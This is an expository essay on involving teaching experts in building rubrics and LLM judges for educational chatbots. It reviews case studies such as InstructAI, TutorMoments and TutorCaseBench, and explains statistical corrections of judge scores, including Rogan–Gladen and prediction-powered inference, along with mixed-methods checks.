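*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team involved experts in designing and evaluating a chatbot. From June to August 2025, one of the researchers worked within a three-person team at a private American university that was building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The experts were mostly consultants at the university's teaching centre, whose job is to give such advice. The researcher observed 70.8 hours of work, had access to the team's messages, and interviewed the developers and some of the experts.

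The developers first needed examples of good advice to train the chatbot and to judge it against. They hoped to record real consultations, but recording could have put lecturers off and damaged the trust that consultations depend on. They then staged conversations with four people who had taught, but these produced too little material, and the transcripts needed a lot of cleaning. Finally, they built a simulator in which an LLM played a lecturer with a problem and experts typed their advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, produced over 130 dialogues. These were still too few for training, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them, but ran out of time to evaluate the synthetic ones directly.

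The developers based their first scoring criteria on "best practices" advice from the internet. They could see that these criteria were generic and that they didn't know enough about teaching to improve them. The project manager guessed that the developers' own criteria would get the judge to about six out of ten, and that experts could raise this to nine.

The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts heard how an LLM judge works, edited the draft criteria, compared the judge's scores with the chatbot's answers, and then tried the chatbot themselves. They made the criteria more descriptive and spotted scores they disagreed with. But they couldn't see how changing a criterion affected the scores, so they couldn't tell whether an edit had helped, and most of their edits were small.

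Several experts also lost track of what they were judging and kept drifting back to what they wanted from the chatbot. One found it hard to remember that the LLM was evaluating the chatbot while the experts were evaluating the criteria. The mistake is understandable and perhaps useful, since a criterion can start from a remark like "I'd want it to ask about class size first". The team might have done better to collect such remarks first and word the criteria afterwards. One expert wanted to see the criteria before the workshop, to have time to connect them with their own work, and another wanted to edit them live.

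After the workshops, the team asked experts to rate whole conversations with the finished criteria. Experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, give ratings and justify them. This proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating, reasoning that they had learned from the workshops how experts would judge. They then adjusted the judge's prompt until the judge's results came closer to the experts' and developers' ratings.

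That was a practical decision, but it weakens the claim that the judge reflects expert opinion. The developers had gone to the experts because they couldn't define good teaching advice themselves, and a few workshops may not have changed that. The paper reports no comparison of the developers' ratings with the experts'. Having one expert rate ten of the same conversations would have been an easy check.

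The simulator tired experts out too. One could manage only 15 to 20 minutes at a time because the problems began to repeat. To stay engaged, this expert chose the more interesting ones. If others did the same, the examples contain too few of the routine problems that lecturers probably bring most often. The same expert suggested speaking the answers instead of typing them.

Experts also worried about who would own their knowledge. One described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though it was "trying to take my job". The experts were willing to help because they trusted the university, and would have been less comfortable helping a company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance whether their material will be used for training, evaluation or a released product, limiting its use, and considering credit as well as hourly pay. These worries matter for the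 quality of the criteria as well as for fairness, because an expert who expects to be replaced has a reason to withhold their best advice.

The study covers one team at one university and doesn't measure whether the experts' edits made the judge more accurate. But the problems it describes have more to do with time and understanding than with anything specific to InstructAI, so other teams will probably have them too.

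### When almost every answer passes

The InstructAI team also had to decide which criteria to keep. The technical lead said that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, "maybe that criterion is not important", and the team would try another that might show more clearly how the models differed.

Dropping a criterion on which two models score the same makes sense when choosing between them, because it can't help with the choice. But similar scores are weak evidence that a criterion is unimportant. Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 pupils, and one teaches a wrong rule for adding fractions to two of them while the other teaches it to ten. Their scores of 99.8% and 99% both look near perfect, but the second chatbot misleads five times as many pupils. A team that dropped the criterion would also fail to notice if the next version got worse on it.

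Perfect scores can also mean that the judge passes every reply. The team could check this by adding 20 replies that break the rule and counting how many the judge flags. If it flags all 20, the criterion can stay as a minimum requirement that doesn't count toward the average used to rank the models.

### Criteria change as people use them

Even experts with plenty of time can't foresee everything they will care about. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this problem "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade answers, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are.

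Nine people who used LLMs at work tried a tool that helps write automatic checks. They used it to judge how well an LLM had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. One participant admitted to giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

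Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely settle their criteria before they have judged some answers. The mechanism is plausible, but a study of nine people doing a short task that the researchers supplied can't establish anything so general. Someone who adds a criterion has noticed something new, but someone who relaxes "all" to "most" may either have realized that the rule was too strict or have got used to the model's mistakes. For example, a teacher who has read 30 replies that solve the whole sum could start to think well of one that solves only half.

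A newer test included teachers. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, which appeared in its final form in 2026, asked five maths teachers, five people who had received tutoring and five LLMs to write criteria for three algebra tasks. They wrote some after reading only the task and then added or revised others after seeing three AI answers. The table shows the average number of criteria per teacher on some of the themes:

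| Theme | Written before seeing answers | Added or revised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons and justification | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Identifying errors | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hinting strategy | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Asking the student questions | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Clear steps | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.8 |

The zero for identifying errors means only that teachers had nothing to add about errors, not that they stopped caring about them. The clearest change is in formatting, which no teacher mentioned until they had seen answers with headings and bullet points.

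Some of the later criteria were improvements. After reading answers that went through the whole solution, one teacher wrote that a response "should stop at step 1" until the student had done that step. An LLM that read the same answers added the opposite criterion, that a response should break down the next steps. In general, the LLMs based their criteria on what was already in the answers, whereas people also reacted to what was wrong or missing.

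But the teachers' criteria also moved towards whatever the answers contained, such as bullet points and encouragement. The paper leaves open whether this is drift or overfitting, partly because no teachers wrote more criteria without seeing any answers. With another 15 minutes, they might have thought of formatting anyway. Showing teachers different answers, chosen at random, would help to settle this. If only those who saw bullet points asked for them, that would show that the criteria depend on which answers teachers see.

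Because criteria drift, the team should wait until after a trial run to freeze the rubric, but it should still freeze it. If criteria keep changing during scoring, a chatbot's mark depends on whether its answers were scored early or late. A sensible order is to draft the criteria, have experts judge a small set of answers from every chatbot in the comparison, revise the criteria, and then freeze them before scoring new answers. The trial needs every chatbot because criteria written after reading only one tend to describe that one. If the rubric has to change again, the team should rescore the old answers and record the reason for the change. For example, it would be reasonable to relax a rule requiring a drawing because pupils can follow the explanation without one, but not because few answers include one.

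### Marking the moment

Most rubrics apply the same rules throughout a conversation, though a hint can be right at one moment and patronizing the next. For its TutorMoments project, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) asks teachers what a tutor should do at a particular moment. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues describe recruiting 27 American teachers with more than three years' experience to read transcripts of online maths tutoring for pupils in grades 2 to 7.

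The teachers marked moments when the tutor should have made the work more accessible or asked for harder thinking, such as having the pupil explain a correct answer. For each moment, they described the situation, what the tutor did and what resulted, in their own words and in 82 words on average. An LLM then reduced these notes to labels, and the majority decided what the moment called for. When several teachers had judged whether a moment was right for support, they all agreed 68% of the time, compared with 63% for harder thinking.

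The test uses 520 moments, half of each kind. An LLM tutor takes over from the human at that point and writes three messages, with another LLM playing the pupil. A judge then decides whether the tutor did what the moment called for without over-helping, which means making the work easier than the pupil needs. The researchers ran seven models with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to use what it knew about great tutoring, and the detailed prompt explained the choice between support and challenge. The table shows three of the models, which all have successors now:

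| Tutor | Right support | Right challenge | Avoids over-helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 62% | 21% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, detailed prompt | 86% | 83% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain prompt | 73% | 22% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 90% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 27% | 5% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 77% | 53% | 67% |

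With the plain prompt, the seven models gave too much help in 40% to 83% of the moments and rarely asked for harder thinking. A criterion that always rewarded support would not have detected the second problem.

The human tutors scored low, but their scores are not an upper limit on how well people can tutor. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) explains that the teachers were looking for moments when the tutoring could have gone better, so the test is full of the human tutors' mistakes. These tutors were trained volunteers and work-study students, and they were not given the detailed prompt, which nearly tells the models what the judge will look for. In human sessions, the judge also found only 55% of the pushes for harder thinking that teachers had noted, compared with 90% of the cases of support. If LLM tutors ask for explanations more explicitly than people do, the judge may find their pushes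 more easily.

A high score also doesn't prove that a tutor adapts to the moment, because one that offers support and asks for an explanation every time can do well on both halves. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared each tutor's mix of moves in the two kinds of moment:

divergence = Σ R(a) × log(R(a) / S(a))

Here R(a) is the share of move a, such as hinting, among the tutor's moves when the moment calls for challenge, and S(a) is its share when the moment calls for support. The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical. For Claude Opus 4.8, the detailed prompt raised the score for right challenge from 21% to 83%, but the divergence stayed at 0.18, about the same as the human tutors'. So the model may have started asking for more explanations regardless of what the moment called for. Claude Sonnet 4.6's divergence rose from 0.13 to 0.35, which looks more like real adaptation.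 These figures are rough. According to Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, they come from only about 100 moments per model and prompt, and the calculation biases them towards zero.

### Borrowing criteria from documented cases

*TutorCaseBench* draws its criteria from case studies of teaching. Its pipeline started with 4,755 papers from an education database and kept 300 that described a student's behaviour, the setting and the teacher's actions in enough detail. For each kind of student in a paper, an LLM extracted quotations about when a strategy applied, how the teacher carried it out and what happened. The LLM then wrote a short conversation ending with the student's difficult behaviour, and a list of criteria based on the strategies that had worked.

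This preserves details that a general rubric would lose. In one case, a student with language difficulties read "5 times more" as an instruction to add five. Simpler wording, such as "double" and "triple", had worked for him. All 11 models corrected the answer, explained multiplication or asked why he had added. Many rubrics would reward these responses, but none of them dealt with the wording. In another case, a student refused to present her work because she thought it was wrong. The models told her that mistakes are fine, but she needed someone to check the work and show her that it was right.

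However, a reply that fails the test isn't necessarily bad. A case study shows that one approach worked for one student, but it seldom shows that other approaches would have failed. When a pupil refused a reading task, the documented solution was to replace it with an activity such as a crossword or colouring. The models tried to calm the pupil and return to the reading, as many teachers might. So the best model's success rate of 55.8% doesn't mean its other replies were wrong.

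Because an answer needs to meet only one criterion, longer lists are also easier to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 67% of cases that asked for the next reply but only 43.3% of those that asked for a plan covering several weeks. The lists averaged 2.90 criteria for replies and 2.45 for plans. If the criteria were equally hard and independent, the shorter lists would lower the success rate only from 67% to about 61%, so most of the gap must have another cause. The models may be worse at planning, or the plans in the papers may be harder to guess.

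Twelve university students, not teachers, checked the pipeline. They compared samples with the source papers and rated the criteria 2.69 out of 3 on average. This suggests that the criteria follow the papers, but it doesn't show that an experienced teacher would choose them.

TutorMoments keeps the real conversation but reduces 82 words of an expert's explanation to a label or two. TutorCaseBench keeps the expert's specific advice, but an LLM invented the conversation around it. For the pupil who can't compare fractions, a TutorMoments label might be "needs support". The full solution would probably fail for giving too much help, but the hint and the drawing of two bars could both pass, although the teacher thinks only the drawing will work. A criterion from a case study of a similar pupil could require the drawing, but it might then fail a reply that uses the chocolate bars. A developer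 could use the label to decide when the pupil needs support and the teacher's rule to decide whether a reply provides it.

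## How can a small expert sample correct and explain many automated scores?

Even with well-worded criteria, an LLM judge will pass some answers that an expert would fail. Experts can't read every answer a chatbot writes, but if they score a hundred, a developer can estimate how far off the judge's average is. Interviews about a few answers can then show why the judge's scores are off, but they need a different sample from the one used for the estimate.

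### Random answers and puzzling answers

The developer should pick answers at random to estimate how wrong the judge's scores are, and puzzling answers, such as ones with conflicting scores, to find out why the judge goes wrong.

*Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial of welfare advice for people aged 60 and over in Newcastle that used both kinds of sample. The researchers invited a random sample of patients to join the trial. For the interviews, they chose 25 participants to include people who had gained money, other help, both or neither.

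Mixing up the two samples can badly distort an estimate. Suppose an LLM judge passes 800 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers, and experts would have passed 700 (a constructed case):

| | Experts would pass | Experts would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 665 | 135 | 800 |
| Judge fails | 35 | 165 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The developer knows only the last column. Suppose experts check 100 answers that the judge passed but pupils complained about, and fail 60 of them. Among all the answers the judge passed, 135 out of 800 are bad, which is 17% rather than 60%. The sample's rate is higher because pupils tend to complain about bad answers, so complaints are useful for finding faults but not for estimating how common they are.

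### Correcting a pass rate

The correction for pass or fail scores requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of answers passed by experts that the judge also passes, which here is 665/700, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of answers failed by experts that the judge also fails. Here it is 165/300, or 0.55, so the judge passes nearly half of the bad answers.

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

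Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They wrote about medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. For the judge, the corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.55 − 1) = 0.35/0.50, or 70%.

The formula works because the judge's overall pass rate combines the good answers it passes with the bad ones it passes. The judge passes 95% of the good answers, which are 70% of the total, and 45% of the bad ones, which are the other 30%, so its overall pass rate is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.80. The correction starts with the 80%, 95% and 45% pass rates and solves for the share of good answers, 70%.

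The same judge would be wrong by a different amount for another chatbot. It would pass 65% of a chatbot's answers if experts would pass 40%, and 94% if experts would pass 98%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge generally overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. This judge overrates chatbots with an expert pass rate below 90% and underrates those above it. It also halves the gap between any two chatbots, so a real improvement of ten points would look like five.

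Even a sample that looks fair can distort the correction. Suppose the judge passed 800 answers and failed 200, and the developer has experts check 50 from each group. Failures are then overrepresented. On average, the estimated sensitivity and specificity would both be about 0.83, and the corrected pass rate would be 96% instead of 70%. The developer can fix this by counting each checked pass as 16 answers (800/50) and each checked failure as four (200/50).

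### Correcting an average score

For scores from 1 to 5, the developer can use the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which survey statisticians have long known as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements.

estimate = judge's average on all answers + (experts' average − judge's average on the checked answers)

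Suppose the judge averages 4.1 on 1,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 100, experts average 3.4 and the judge averages 4.0. The estimated expert average for the 1,000 answers is 4.1 + (3.4 − 4.0) = 3.5. This is slightly above the experts' 3.4 because the judge scored the 100 answers a little lower than the 1,000, which suggests they were slightly worse.

The standard error depends on how much the judge's scores vary, and on how much the gap between judge and experts varies from answer to answer:

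standard error = √(SD of the gaps² / checked answers + SD of judge's scores² / other answers)

If the standard deviation (SD) is 0.7 for the gaps between the experts' and the judge's scores and 0.8 for the judge's scores, the corrected average has a standard error of √(0.49/100 + 0.64/1,000), or about 0.074. If the experts' scores have an SD of 1.0, their average alone has a standard error of 1.0/√100 = 0.10. The 95% interval narrows from 3.2–3.6 with experts alone to about 3.35–3.65 with the judge's help. Without the judge, experts would have to score about 180 answers instead of 100 to match that precision.

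These savings may be limited. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no correction can reduce the number of expert scores needed by more than half. A school that uses a cheap model to judge a better one should therefore expect smaller savings.

### When the judge adds nothing

The method gains nothing if the gaps between the judge's and experts' scores vary as much as the experts' scores do. In the worked case, the judge's scores correlate at about 0.72 with the experts'. If that correlation fell below 0.44 while the spread of both sets of scores stayed the same, the simple correction would be less precise than using the experts' scores alone.

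A constant error does no harm, though. If a judge always scored exactly one point too high, a few expert checks would reveal the error, and the developer could subtract one point from every score. A judge whose errors vary unpredictably is much less useful, even if its average score is right.

*PPI++* (2023) reduces the risk by giving the judge's scores a weight between 0, which uses the expert scores alone, and 1, which gives the simple correction. In the worked case, the best weight is about 0.82, which only lowers the standard error from 0.074 to 0.073. The paper describes this tuning as essentially never worse than using expert scores alone.

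That promise fails when there are few expert scores, because the developer has to estimate the weight from them too. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate how good a judge has to be for the tuned method to help. If scores follow a bell curve and judge scores are unlimited, the correlation between judge and expert scores must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of answers that experts scored. That is about 0.10 with 100 answers and 0.24 with 20. They also find that using the same expert scores to choose the weight and to calculate the average tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the expert scores in half avoids this, but requires a somewhat better judge.

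The Rogan–Gladen correction needs more expert scores than the difference estimator to reach the same precision. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.55 come from 100 random answers, 70 of which the experts passed. The corrected pass rate of 70% then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The experts' own pass rate on those 100 answers has a standard error of only 4.6 points, so the developer would do better to report that rate and ignore the judge's scores. The difference estimator, with each pass scored as 1 and each failure as 0, has a standard error of 4.2 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples the difference estimator is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen, provided that the answers sent to the experts are chosen independently of both the experts' and the judge's scores.

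According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 0.85 on both before the Rogan–Gladen correction can do better than using expert scores alone. They tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, and none was good enough. The older GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

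Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the share of good answers changes. If a chatbot gets harder questions next month and answers fewer of them well, the average gap between judge and experts will change, and last month's difference correction will be wrong. But if the judge still passes 95% of good answers and 45% of bad ones, the old sensitivity and specificity will give the right correction. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased under this kind of change.

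### The experts' mistakes stay in

Both corrections move the judge's scores towards the experts', even when the experts are wrong. In the programming example about distances on Earth, the judge and the expert both took off a point for correct advice about rounding. Their scores matched, so the correction would have left the mistake in place.

The interval doesn't cover such mistakes either. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth and assume that people agree or have settled their differences. If a second expert scored the same random 100 answers and averaged 3.9 instead of 3.4, the estimate would be 4.0 instead of 3.5, a change more than three times the margin of error of 0.15. Scoring more answers would narrow both intervals but wouldn't remove the gap between the two estimates. Publishing an estimate for each expert is better than publishing one average with a reassuringly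 small margin.

The correction also fails if experts see the judge's scores first and move their own scores towards them. The gap between the two sets of scores will then shrink, and the judge will seem better than it is.

### Comparing two chatbots

A correction based on one chatbot's answers works for other chatbots only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for all of them. Suppose a new chatbot writes more convincing wrong answers, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.55 to 0.30. If experts would pass 70% of both chatbots' answers, the judge would pass 87.5% of the new one's, and the old correction would lower that only to 85%. The new chatbot would wrongly appear 15 points better than the old one.

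Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how bad this can get on real data. He compared the answers of two small, older models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions from a standard benchmark. The true accuracy of each model was known, and Gemma was ahead by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
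|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one check for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a check for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a check for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and sharing one check between models made the error much larger. Using Rogan–Gladen with a separate check for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead.

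The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, which was a warning sign because dividing by a number that small magnifies every error. But in mathematics, where the two models were almost equal and the judge's quality did not clearly differ between them, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no clear difference in the judge's quality is therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction when the chatbots are close.

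Fiedler recommends that researchers report whether scores are raw or corrected, how many human-scored answers the correction uses, and whether the compared models shared those answers. They should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals. If these are poor, they should make a weaker claim rather than search for the method with the most favourable result.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, list 45 questions for anyone using an LLM judge, including what the criteria miss, what harm a wrong result could do, and who will maintain or retire the judge. They point out that most users validate a judge only by its correlation with a reference score, which ignores the consequences of acting on its scores. For an educational chatbot, evaluators should also report who the experts were and whether they had taught the pupils in question. Such details are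 often missing. Thomas and colleagues cite a review in which 51.5% of articles on AI in higher education had no reliability figures or coding protocol.

### Interviews first, or scores first

A developer can learn the size of the judge's error from a correction, but not its cause. Researchers call the combination of numbers and interviews mixed methods, and which they collect first depends on what they already know.

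A team without good criteria should start with interviews. *Missed opportunities in mixed methods EdTech research?* (Peters and Fàbregues, 2023) describes a study of how online postgraduates learn inside and outside their courses. No suitable questionnaire existed, so the researchers first studied 12 students at three universities in depth. They used what they learned to write a questionnaire, which 178 students answered. Similarly, a chatbot team can interview teachers, turn the reasons behind their judgments into a rubric, and have an automated judge apply it to thousands of answers.

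If a team already has a rubric but doesn't understand the scores, it should analyze them before interviewing experts. *User Personas for eHealth Regarding the Self-Management of Depressive Symptoms* used survey results to decide whom to interview and what to ask. A chatbot team would look for patterns in the scores, such as a group of answers that the automated judge rates highly and teachers don't, and then interview teachers about examples.

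The random sample can supply the examples for expert interviews. Once experts have scored 100 random answers, the developer can ask them about the ten with the largest gaps between expert and automated scores, rather than look for new ones. Ten answers chosen because they are puzzling can't later serve as a random sample.

The developer should also use the experts' original scores for the correction, even if an expert changes some of them during the interview. The interview covers only answers where the expert's and the judge's scores were far apart, so the changes will probably bring the expert closer to the judge, while equally doubtful scores elsewhere stay as they were. If the interview reveals that the experts misunderstood a criterion, they should rescore all 100 answers.

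### Setting scores beside reasons

A joint display is a table that puts numbers next to related interview findings, with a conclusion drawn from both. The example below is invented. It divides the 100 randomly chosen answers from the worked case into groups, and two experts have scored every answer.

| Answers | Number | Judge's average | Experts' average | Reason given in interviews | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
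| Full solutions sent to beginners | 40 | 4.5 | 3.3 | "The maths is right, but he'll just copy it." | Add a criterion about leaving the pupil something to do |
| Very short replies | 10 | 2.9 | 3.3 | Pupils can ask for more if they need it | Tell the judge not to mark down brevity alone |
| Hints that ask pupils to compare fractions | 10 | 3.9 | 3.5 (one expert gave 5, the other 2) | The experts imagined different pupils | State what the pupil knows, then have the experts rescore |
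| All others | 40 | 3.8 | 3.5 | No common reason | Keep correcting the average |

The judge averages 4.0 overall and the experts 3.4. The full solutions account for 0.48 of this 0.6-point gap (40 of the 100 answers, with an average gap of 1.2), so the developer should deal with them first. The scores are needed to show this, because the teachers might have talked just as much about the hints in their interviews. Without the interviews, though, a developer might have guessed that the solutions contained mistakes and spent weeks checking the mathematics.

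The hints need a different response. Changing the judge would achieve nothing until the experts know which pupil they are scoring for.

*Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods* describes how the two sources in such a comparison can confirm each other, broaden the picture by covering different aspects, or conflict. *Applying mixed methods to pilot feasibility studies to inform intervention trials* warns against looking only for agreement. For example, in the row on full solutions, the teachers agree that the answers are correct, which confirms part of the judge's high score, but the useful finding is what they add about copying.

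### When scores and interviews conflict

Moffatt and colleagues' questionnaires showed almost no effect of the welfare advice on health or social life, but the people they interviewed described large benefits, including better food, fewer worries about bills and "peace of mind". The researchers had analysed the two sets of data separately, so neither result had influenced the other.

They considered six ways to explore the conflict: treating the methods as answering different questions, checking the quality of each, checking whether the two groups of people were comparable, collecting more data, looking at how the advice service had worked in practice, and asking whether the questionnaires and interviews had measured the same outcomes.

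Several factors helped explain the conflict between the questionnaire and the interviews. The trial was a small pilot that could detect only large effects. At the first follow-up, people who had started to receive extra money had been getting it for only two months on average, but by the later interviews nearly all the participants had been receiving benefits for at least 17 months. The interviewees also said that money would not cure their existing illnesses. The conflict was smaller than it first seemed, because much of the questionnaire was about health, while much of the benefit was to daily life.

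The interviews could still have made the service look too good, since people may be reluctant to criticize a service that helped them. *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service* later used the same six approaches in a trial where the interviews were again more positive than the numbers.

Suppose a chatbot's corrected average rises from 3.5 to 3.9 after an update, but teachers say in interviews that it has got worse. The developer shouldn't let the score win merely because it rests on more answers. There are several things to check:

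- Did the teachers read typical answers, or only the ones that pupils brought to them?
- Did experts check the judge on answers from the new version, or is the correction left over from the old one?
- Do the criteria cover what the teachers are complaining about? If they dislike how long the chatbot takes to answer, a score for each reply can't show it.

If the conflict remains, the developer can give teachers a random mix of answers from both versions without saying which is which. If the teachers prefer the new answers, their complaint may be about a few memorable failures or something other than the answers. If they prefer the old ones, the rubric probably rewards the wrong things.

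### When to repeat the expert check

A correction describes one judge scoring one chatbot's answers to one group of students. When something changes, the developer may still be able to use the old expert scores:

| What has changed | Are the old expert scores still useful? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge or its prompt | Yes | Run the new judge on the answers that experts have already scored |
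| The chatbot | Not for correcting the new chatbot's scores | Have experts score a random sample of its answers |
| The course or the students | Only for the old course or students | Have experts score a random sample from the new setting |
| The criteria | No | Have experts rescore the old answers with the new criteria |

The first row needs no new work from experts, so there is no reason to skip it. Small changes to a judge's prompt can change its scores a great deal. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the prompt's examples, increasing the share that showed accepted answers. On one set of questions about videos, this raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points, although the answers were the same. More examples of rejected answers had no such effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples, averaging over at least four different sets of them and comparing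 the judge with people on each new kind of material.

The gap between the judge's scores and the experts' can change when the students change, even if the chatbot and judge stay the same. Suppose the judge passes brief hints for both beginners and pupils revising for a test, but experts think the hints are good enough only for the revising pupils. If the experts checked only answers given to revising pupils, the gap would look small, and the developer would have no reason to suspect a larger one for beginners.

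A small expert check can detect a large change in the average gap between judge and experts. Suppose experts score 40 random answers from a new course, and the gaps again have a standard deviation of 0.7. The change in the average gap from the original 100 answers then has a standard error of √(0.49/100 + 0.49/40), or about 0.13. The average gap would have to move by more than a quarter of a point before the change was clear. If a smaller shift would change the school's decision, 40 answers are too few.
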